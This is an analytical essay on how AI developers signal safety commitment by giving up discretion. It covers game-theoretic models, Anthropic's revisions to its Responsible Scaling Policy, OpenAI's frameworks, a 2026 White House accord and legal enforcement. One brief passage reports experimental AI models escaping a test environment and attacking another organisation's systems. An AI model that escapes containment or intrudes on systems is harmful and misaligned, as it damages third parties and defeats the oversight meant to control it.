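# Giving up discretion as a signal of an AI developer's commitment to safety

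## When giving up a choice tells outsiders something

Discretion is an AI developer's freedom to decide later, by its own judgment, whether to train, use or release a model. A developer gives up discretion when it hands part of that decision to someone else, or settles the decision in advance by a rule it cannot easily change. Companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability of their time, have mostly kept their discretion. Many publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that particular model capabilities call for, but they can usually rewrite it. Governments, customers and prospective employees therefore have to guess how closely a company will follow its framework once doing so becomes expensive.

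A developer may make a pledge that a court can enforce, let a board or regulator hold back a release, let outside testers publish what they find, or let employees criticise it in public. Each of these arrangements constrains the developer, and may be a heavier burden on one that does not mean what it promises. Where it is, accepting the arrangement is a signal, meaning an action from which outsiders can infer a developer's intentions because a developer with other intentions would not take it.

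### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a developer announces that it will stop work on a model if tests show that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The managers mean it, and the announcement wins them goodwill. Two years later, the test results are worrying but inconclusive, the company has spent most of its money on the model, and a competitor is about to release a similar one. The managers now want to continue, though their values need not have changed. They made the promise partly to win trust, and the company already has that trust.

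Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the outset but the policymaker will later prefer to depart from it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem arises even for a government with a fixed, agreed objective and a good understanding of the economy. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but would pay for dams and levees if houses stood there. People would stay away if they were sure the levees would never come. Because they expect the levees, they build houses, and the army engineers then build the levees. In the two-period version of the argument, the best initial plan takes account of how people's expectations of later policy affect their earlier behaviour. A policymaker who chooses afresh in the second period ignores that effect, because the earlier behaviour has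 already happened. The later choice is sensible when it is made, but the overall outcome is worse. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. They recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and institutions that make the rules slow to change, for example by having new fiscal and monetary rules take effect only after two years.

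Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considered how someone might escape the problem by restricting his own choices. His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who knows about the bet has to believe that he won't pay more. A forfeit of only $1,000 would not work, because the buyer would still gain from any price below $19,000 and the seller could work that out. Schelling applied the same thinking to promises, observing that a corporation's "right" to be sued is the power to make a commitment, since few people would lend to a company that they could not take to court. Such a promise is a credible commitment, meaning that outsiders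 have reason to believe it because the promiser either cannot break it or would lose too much by doing so.

Schelling's bet costs nothing if the buyer keeps to his price. Other signals cost the same whatever happens afterwards. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) gave these two mechanisms the names that political scientists still use. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty he will suffer later if he fails to follow through, such as anger among voters. He sinks costs by taking on an expense at the start, such as mobilising troops. For an AI developer, a contract that imposes a large payment for releasing an untested model would tie hands, while money already spent on a safety laboratory is a sunk cost. In Fearon's game, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. *Decoding Intentions*,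 a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to AI. It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. But a public commitment ties a company's hands only if somebody will penalise it for a breach.

Real signals do not always fit neatly into Fearon's two types. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation both costs money and improves the odds of winning a war, and that bluffing becomes possible again in a model with both effects. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, raises a more basic challenge, arguing that states seldom tie their hands at all when they promise to fight. He finds that every alliance since 1945 contains flexible language that lets a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty,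 and that there are no clear violations once this language is taken into account. A record without violations can therefore mean that the terms required very little. Reiter confines his claim to commitments to go to war, where a mistake may be catastrophic, and he expects people to bind themselves more readily where flexibility is worth less. Flexibility is worth a great deal to a company racing to build frontier models, so one should expect its promises to contain escape routes, meaning ways to avoid what a commitment requires without openly breaking it, such as amending the commitment or narrowing its definitions.

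### A small model

Some arithmetic shows how much a promise has to cost before it tells outsiders anything. Take two developers. The sincere one would stop at the danger point with or without a promise. The insincere one would carry on if it could. The model needs these quantities:

- p is the chance that the promise will one day forbid something that the insincere developer wants to do, and B is what that developer would gain by doing it.
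- q is the chance that someone punishes a breach, and F is what the punishment costs, in fines or lost business.
- v is the chance that a veto holder, a person or body with formal power to delay or block the developer's decision, actually stops the breach.
- R is the value of outsiders' trust, which the developer collects when it makes the promise.
- e is the cost of unnecessary delays, such as a long review of a model that turns out to be safe. Every developer that promises pays it.

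The sincere developer loses nothing at the danger point, because it would have stopped anyway. It promises whenever R is at least e. The insincere developer has more to lose. If a penalty stands behind the promise, that developer will, at the danger point, either give up B or break its word and expect to pay qF, whichever is cheaper. Seen from the start, this adds p·min(B, qF) to the cost of promising. If a veto stands behind the promise, the developer tries to go ahead and fails with probability v, which adds p·v·B. The promise separates the two developers only when the sincere one finds it worth making and the insincere one does not:

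e ≤ R < e + the extra cost

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.3, B is $2 billion, R is $100 million and e is $20 million. Before any extra cost, either developer would gain a net $80 million by promising, so the extra cost has to exceed $80 million to deter the insincere one.

| What stands behind the promise | Extra cost to the insincere developer | Its total cost, to compare with R = $100 million | Who promises |
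|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million, q = 0.5 | $0.15 million | $20.15 million | Both |
| Fine of $600 million, q = 0.5 | $90 million | $110 million | Only the sincere developer |
| Veto that is certain, v = 1 | $600 million | $620 million | Only the sincere developer |
| Veto with v = 0.1 | $60 million | $80 million | Both |

The $1 million fine is far too small to matter. With even odds of punishment, it would have to exceed about $533 million. A veto that is certain to be used is more than enough, but the same veto on paper is not enough if its holder would use it only one time in ten. The probability of use has to be above about v = 0.13, and it could easily be lower for a board that fears for the company's finances or hears of a release only the day before. When both developers promise, outsiders learn nothing from the promise, and those who understand this will not give the full R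 for it.

Experiments give some support to the idea that a small penalty adds about as little credibility as no penalty. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) tested how costs affect the credibility of signals in international relations. For tied hands and sunk costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. The exception was reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start and can recover by keeping its word. These raised credibility even when they were low. A deposit that a developer gets back if it honours its safety promise would be a reducible cost.

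Sunk costs alone do little in the model because they raise e for both developers, but they can help a weak veto. Suppose every developer that makes the promise must also spend $40 million on safety research, which raises e to $60 million. The net gain from promising falls to $40 million, so the veto with v = 0.1, which adds $60 million, is now enough to separate the two developers, though the sincere one must also pay for the research.

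Revealing which developers are sincere is a different aim from preventing the dangerous act, and a promise can achieve one without the other. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars of international relations often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them. If trust were worth $700 million instead of $100 million, the insincere developer would make the promise even under a certain veto, since its total cost is only $620 million. Outsiders would learn nothing about its intentions, but the veto would still stop every release that the promise forbids. The $600 million fine keeps the insincere developer from promising, but a developer that had somehow promised anyway would break its promise, because an expected $300 million punishment is small beside a $2 billion gain. To change that decision at q = 0.5, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion.

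Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar result for states. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their basic model, a penalty at least as large as the gain from aggression makes an aggressive state keep its promise and behave like a restrained one. But no penalty makes the two types send different signals, because the aggressive state always prefers making the promise to facing a preventive war. They are even more pessimistic about sunk costs, because an aggressive state gains more from reassuring its rivals than a restrained one does, and so will incur any sunk cost the restrained state will.

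A voluntary promise can still do good even if some developers refuse to make it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulated pairs of developers racing for a large prize, where skipping precautions makes a developer faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the unsafe route is one and a half times as fast, their formulas show that competition pushes developers to take the risk when the chance of disaster is between roughly 33% and 78%, though both would do better by being careful. Below that range, risk-taking is better for everyone in the model, and punishing all of it does harm. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safety, and punished only those who committed and then cheated. This improved safety within the range without stifling useful risk-taking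 elsewhere. It works partly because the punishment slows the cheater down in the race instead of charging it a fixed sum, which removes some of the advantage it sought. It also helps that the other players can see who cheated, which outsiders often cannot do with a real AI company.

The small model is limited because outsiders do not know the values that go into it. Suppose a veto has v = 0.2. If B is $5 billion, the veto adds $300 million to the insincere developer's cost, and the promise separates the two developers. If B is $500 million, the veto adds only $30 million, and the promise does not separate them. An observer who does not know which value of B is right cannot tell what the promise means. B can also grow. Patell and Guest warn that sums which look enormous today might look trivial to whoever controls a much more powerful AI, and a fine fixed in dollars would likewise shrink relative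 to a developer's gains.

Some developers are sincere but wrong about the risk. A company that believes its models are safe expects the promise never to constrain it, so it promises as readily as a careful company does, and may then dismiss a real warning as a false alarm. No penalty for bad faith can distinguish the two companies, but a veto holder with its own evidence could still stop the mistaken one. Intentions also change, as Patell and Guest point out, because the people in charge leave or come to want different things. The managers in the example of the biological weapon test were sincere when they promised but unwilling when the time came. If they had foreseen this, they might have wanted a strong veto over themselves and seen the chance of being blocked as a benefit.

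### Five questions about any arrangement

Nobody can measure these quantities directly, so judging a particular arrangement has to start with its terms and the people who apply them. Five questions help assess whether the arrangement would be burdensome enough to deter an insincere developer.

- Who holds the power? Schelling saw that his house buyer was only as committed as the other party to the bet was hard to reach, because the seller could pay that party to call the bet off. A veto holder who depends on the developer for a job or for money may be just as easy to win over, and v is then low.
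- What triggers it? Even a certain veto separates the two developers in the example only if p is above 0.04. A developer that can define danger so narrowly that the promise will almost never apply has escaped without touching the veto. Schelling's advice was to tie a commitment to visible acts and leave little room for judgment. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, recommends promises that depend on warning signs. Where a measure makes sense only if every frontier company adopts it, the site suggests a promise conditional on the others, with an explanation of what assurance from them would be enough.
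- What can the holder see? Nobody can punish or block a breach without knowing of it, so both q and v depend on access to test results and to the model itself, and on getting that access before the release.
- What does a breach cost? The answer includes lost customers and staff as well as fines, and it matters whether the loss grows with the gain. A blocked release takes away whatever the release was worth.
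- Who can change or end the arrangement? If the developer can do so alone and overnight, it can wait until the promise becomes inconvenient and then withdraw it. A long notice period, like the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed, would at least hold the developer to its old terms through the decision it was trying to avoid.

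## Promises the developer can rewrite

A developer can usually amend its own safety framework, so the small model needs another quantity, a, for the value of the trust a developer loses by rewriting its promise. At the danger point, the insincere developer can give up B, break its word and expect to pay qF, or rewrite the promise and lose a. It will choose the smallest loss, so the promise adds p·min(B, qF, a) to its costs. With the earlier figures, where p is 0.3 and the net gain from promising is $80 million, a would have to exceed about $267 million to deter the insincere developer. If a were lower, a larger fine for breaches would not deter it.

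### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made early and unusually specific promises in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which match dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Before training such a model, Anthropic promised to make its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. It also promised to have leading experts try to extract dangerous help from the model, and to deploy it only if they failed.

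Anthropic said it would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method, and every three months, to see whether it was approaching the next level. It designed the tests to give an early warning, aiming for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model triggered a warning before the next safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training, and could resume without them only if a closer analysis found the test too cautious. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This directly addressed time inconsistency, since a company with money in reserve has less reason to change its mind when a pause is required.

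The only situation Anthropic described that might justify a substantial loosening was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic would consult governments before acting. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and in a footnote Anthropic ruled out using the existence of equally dangerous language models at other companies as a reason to relax a model's safety level.

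Thirteen months later, Anthropic changed its position on competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise to pause training, but a new footnote let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add only a little to an existing risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

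Anthropic also changed definitions. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to leave out theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question mostly did not depend on theft. That may well be right, but a developer trying to escape its commitments would also narrow a requirement just as it began to apply.

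On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the entire industry. Anthropic gave a collective action problem as the reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events.

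| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that lag behind capabilities | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Of the safeguards it recommends for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Competitors' dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk | A possible part of the case for going ahead |
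| Plans for stronger safeguards | Conditions to meet before training or deployment | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Test results, where possible, after deployment | A Risk Report on all public models every three to six months |
| Amendments | The board approves them after consulting the trust | The same, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

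The trust in the last row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who hold no Anthropic shares and elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic had announced the approval rule along with the first version. Under that rule, the trustees could object to the 2026 rewrite but could not stop it, and nobody outside the company had any say. Version 3.0 gave the trust a stronger role in one situation. Both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors' models make its own contribution to the risk small.

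The policy lacks the kind of notice period that Kydland and Prescott recommended. In 2024 Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect, but since February 2026 it has allowed itself to publish on the same day. It revised the policy four more times by July. One revision strengthened outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Two others redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which determines when several of the remaining promises apply. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if overall progress is steady, a model does not cross the threshold merely because progress would have been much slower without it. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

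### The argument over version 3

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and published a long personal defence of it. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR's original proposal also let a company continue when its competitors posed an unacceptable risk, provided it admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had firmly promised to stop even if others did not. He said the policies had other purposes: to make companies build safeguards urgently, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build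 agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky also doubted that a company would make the world safer by stopping alone. Some companies not far behind would see an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. A pause might shock governments into acting, but he thought this unlikely because of what he called a "grey zone" in the evidence. A company may become unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic, for example, activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company that stopped under such conditions would look alarmist.

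Karnofsky also argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely. Staff who assessed a model therefore knew that finding it dangerous could greatly damage the company. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure to conclude that models fell below the thresholds. He thought difficult but achievable targets worked better. For example, he credited the policy with getting many teams to work together to stop users from tricking Claude into giving weapons advice.

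Critics asked why Anthropic had not kept the old promise until it had to invoke an exception. Karnofsky replied that the policy was already doing harm every day, and that dropping a commitment at the last moment would send other companies a worse message. He also denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, noting that he had begun pushing for this revision in February 2025 and needed a year to complete it.

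Despite these arguments, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, the commentator Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that such promises from any AI company are worthless, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. They also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

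The 2023 text supports what Karnofsky says about the power to amend, but gives less support to what he says about competitors. Its example of an emergency was a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and the broader language about other developers appeared only in 2024. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers continued, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore able to use an ordinary amendment to remove a restraint that its original emergency clause would have left in place.

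Karnofsky's point about distorted judgment is harder to answer. A company that must stop when it finds danger has a reason not to find it, so a stricter promise may apply less often. Outside assessment of the models would reduce this problem, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, have made the final decision under both the 2024 and 2026 versions of the policy.

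Karnofsky also conceded that a company with little interest in safety would probably abandon such a commitment as soon as it became a constraint. In the terms of the model, he expected *a* to be small. Anthropic's experience is consistent with this, although nobody can measure the loss precisely. The company lost trust among its closest observers, but nine months later it had a stock market debut that *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described as a "blockbuster". An insincere developer could reasonably have made the 2023 promise to gain goodwill, expecting to rewrite the promise later with an acceptable loss. Outsiders therefore could not infer much about Anthropic's intentions from the promise alone, even if Anthropic was sincere and the policy improved its safeguards.

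### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what other developers are doing. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a competitor close behind has weak safeguards, or when Anthropic cannot tell whether one does. A company in a tight race will often be in that position. Anthropic clarified in the April version that it may also pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

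The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework, lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which applied even if another developer was only about to pass a threshold. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and outsiders can easily check only the announcement.

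OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a far more demanding promise. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Carrying out the promise could mean giving up most of the company's commercial prospects, but OpenAI gives up much less by making it, because OpenAI itself judges whether a competitor is close enough to AGI, careful enough and compatible enough with its values.

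Conditional promises can still be rational for a sincere developer. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to pause. Each cell below shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B would both rather pause together than race, but each does best if it races while the other pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to pause whatever happens, B will race and get a payoff of 4, while A gets 0. If A promises to pause only if B does, and B believes it, B can get 3 by pausing or 1 by racing. B will therefore pause, and A will also get 3.

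The condition also protects A against a rival that prefers to race. Karnofsky denied that the AI industry was in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thought some companies would welcome a competitor's pause and were not looking for a way to stop together. Suppose B gets 3.5 instead of 1 when both continue. B will then continue whatever A promises, but if A's promise is conditional, A also continues and gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by pausing alone.

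All of this assumes that A can see what B does. Let d be the chance that A discovers in time that B is secretly continuing. If A discovers it, both race and B gets 1; if not, B gets 4. Cheating is worth 4 − 3d to B on average, so B will prefer an honest pause, worth 3, only if d is above one third. False alarms raise this threshold. Let f be the chance that A wrongly accuses an honest B and continues, which leaves B with 0. An honest pause is then worth only 3(1 − f) on average, so d must exceed f by more than one third. With false alarms 20% of the time, A would have to catch more than about 53% of secret violations.

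Outsiders also need to see the evidence. Once B has paused, A can raise its own payoff from 3 to 4 by continuing, and it could accuse B of cheating as an excuse. AI Lab Watch advises explaining in advance what assurance would be enough, which would make this harder, but Anthropic has not defined the "strong evidence" that its promises require. Karnofsky acknowledged that a company can hardly know the state of its competitors' safeguards or what their unreleased models can do. He saw these clauses mainly as a way to signal intentions and thought that, as written, they had little effect, good or bad.

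### The voluntary steps of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced three voluntary steps alongside proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its protections against misuse improved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described this pause as an effort to let safety measures keep up with development. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making AI more capable. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

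*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that the delay was a real sacrifice: six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. A commenter on the same post added that Anthropic was making other sacrifices. According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

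The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much dangerous capabilities would be delayed if pretraining stopped for six weeks while other research and development continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a median delay of only two to three days. The other work probably explains most of the difference between six weeks and a few days, since researchers can improve their methods in the meantime and use them when training begins. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

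In the model, the 14-day wait mattered more, but only if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of AI research. The median delay was then about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumptions that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model. Lifland described the estimates for the longer wait as highly uncertain.

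Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A company can lose a lot from a delay that does little to postpone dangerous AI, and what the delay reveals about the company depends on how much it loses. But if Anthropic's research hardly slows down, it may also lose less than a six-week delay suggests.

How much an observer should learn from the delay depends on how likely an insincere company would have been to accept it too. Suppose the observer starts by giving Anthropic a 50% chance of being sincere, and thinks a sincere company would have an 80% chance of accepting such a delay. If an insincere company would have a 10% chance of accepting it, the delay should raise the observer's estimate to about 89%. If that chance is 40%, perhaps because the company badly needs to placate its critics, the estimate should rise only to about 67%.

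Anthropic did have critics to placate. Nolan reported that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement. A costly sacrifice would normally lower a company's share price, so the rise is weak evidence that investors expected the steps to pay for themselves. But rumours were also circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

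Even an expensive delay gives Anthropic no new reason to be careful later. The delay is a sunk cost rather than one of Quek's reducible costs, because nothing Anthropic does in January can change how many weeks it lost. The delay does show that Anthropic was willing to wait six weeks under the conditions of late 2026, when it could choose the timing and length. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it had to wait a year, or if a competitor had just overtaken it.

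Anthropic retains discretion over its future decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but the company itself would make that judgment. The 14-day wait may prove more informative than the delay, because Anthropic will face the same choice with every new model, including very valuable ones. Outsiders will learn from it only if they can find out when Anthropic starts using each model for research.

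Amodei described the measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, the current version of the Responsible Scaling Policy was still the one from July, which contains none of the three measures. If Anthropic adds them, its board can remove them after consulting the trust.

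## Making a safety promise legally enforceable

A developer may hesitate to break a promise if a court can punish the breach. But courts act only when somebody brings a claim, and the law limits who has standing, the right to bring a particular claim. Even when a promise matters to millions of people, only one official, or nobody, may have standing to enforce it.

### An accord without an enforcer

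On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

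1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

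The reference to hacking followed several accidents. The most serious was in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no regulatory requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for companies that fail to comply, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and Amodei described it as only "a start". An insincere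 developer could sign the accord as readily as a sincere one, unless it expected customers or employees to punish a breach.

### Contract

A contract lets each party sue the other for breach, but an outsider can sue only if the parties intended the contract to benefit that outsider. The claimant must show that both sides agreed to the term, each gave something in return, and the breach caused a loss. A published safety framework will usually fail this test because nobody gave the developer anything in exchange for it. A large customer could get an enforceable promise by making safety tests a condition of its purchase, and the developer could then change that promise only with the customer's consent.

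A customer that wants the new model quickly may be happy to release the developer from its promise. Schelling saw the same weakness in committing oneself through a bet with a third party, since the other side can pay the third party to cancel it. If the developer breaks its promise, the customer can normally recover only its own losses, which may be far smaller than the harm to everyone else. Courts order a party to do something, or to stop, mainly when money would not be an adequate remedy.

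US courts also refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is out of proportion to the loss the parties could have expected. This makes it difficult for a developer to copy Schelling's house buyer. In the small model, only a fine of more than $4 billion stopped the insincere developer at the danger point. If a contract required the developer to pay a customer that much for releasing an untested model, a judge could see the payment as an unenforceable penalty.

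Outsiders may not know what a contract requires. OpenAI's safety committee has a contractual right to approve the company's safety decisions, but OpenAI has not published the wording, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates that monitors the company's restructuring.

### Charity law and Musk v. Altman

A commitment under charity law is harder to undo, because an organisation that holds assets for a charitable purpose cannot simply decide to use them for something else. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. California treats the assets of such a nonprofit as permanently dedicated to its purpose, and the state's attorney general has a duty to protect them. The attorney general must first show a court that the directors have diverted the assets or neglected the purpose. The court can then block a transaction, remove the directors,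 or order them to restore what they took.

Members of the public have no standing to bring such a case. Directors do, but donors generally do not unless they attached conditions to their gifts. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, but he left its board in 2018, six years before he sued. His case, Musk v. Altman, therefore relied heavily on what he said the other founders had promised him about the use of his money. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

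The verdict does not stop California's attorney general from enforcing OpenAI's charitable purpose, since the state was not a party to the case. He had already used his power without going to trial. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that a year and a half of investigation, including extensive negotiations with OpenAI, produced concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. The public got those concessions because one official chose to bargain for them, and a different official might have asked for less. Musk's suit failed, but it put evidence on the public record, including sworn testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested two delays.

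A purpose as broad as benefiting humanity gives a court little basis for deciding whether a company should have released a particular model. Enforcing a charitable purpose is also not an option against Anthropic, which started as a company and holds no charitable assets.

### Duties of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue if directors fail to do this, so the people the purpose is meant to protect cannot enforce it in court.

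The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. In September 2026, Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, at which a 2% stake would be worth about $28 billion. If the company is publicly traded, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Anthropic's stock market debut therefore made it far easier to bring such a claim against its directors.

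OpenAI's nonprofit owns more than a fifth of the company, so it easily qualifies to sue. But as Not For Private Gain pointed out, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board in September 2026. They would have had to approve a lawsuit over their own decisions.

Winning would be harder than qualifying to sue. The shareholders must show that the directors were poorly informed, had a conflict of interest, or made a decision that no sensible person would approve. Suppose a board reads worrying test results and releases the model anyway, because it believes a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. If the directors recorded their reasons, a court would probably accept the decision. Shareholders who won could have the decision blocked, but they would rarely recover money from directors who had no personal conflict.

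A public benefit corporation can normally change its purpose if its board and holders of a majority of its shares agree. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require the nonprofit to consent, and to give them 21 days' notice first.

### Laws against misleading statements

Consumer-protection laws forbid businesses to mislead the public, so a developer that advertises safeguards it does not use may break the law, even if nobody can sue it for breaking a promise. Whoever sues generally has to prove that the statement was likely to mislead people, but often does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. In California, the attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private individuals who lost money or property can sue.

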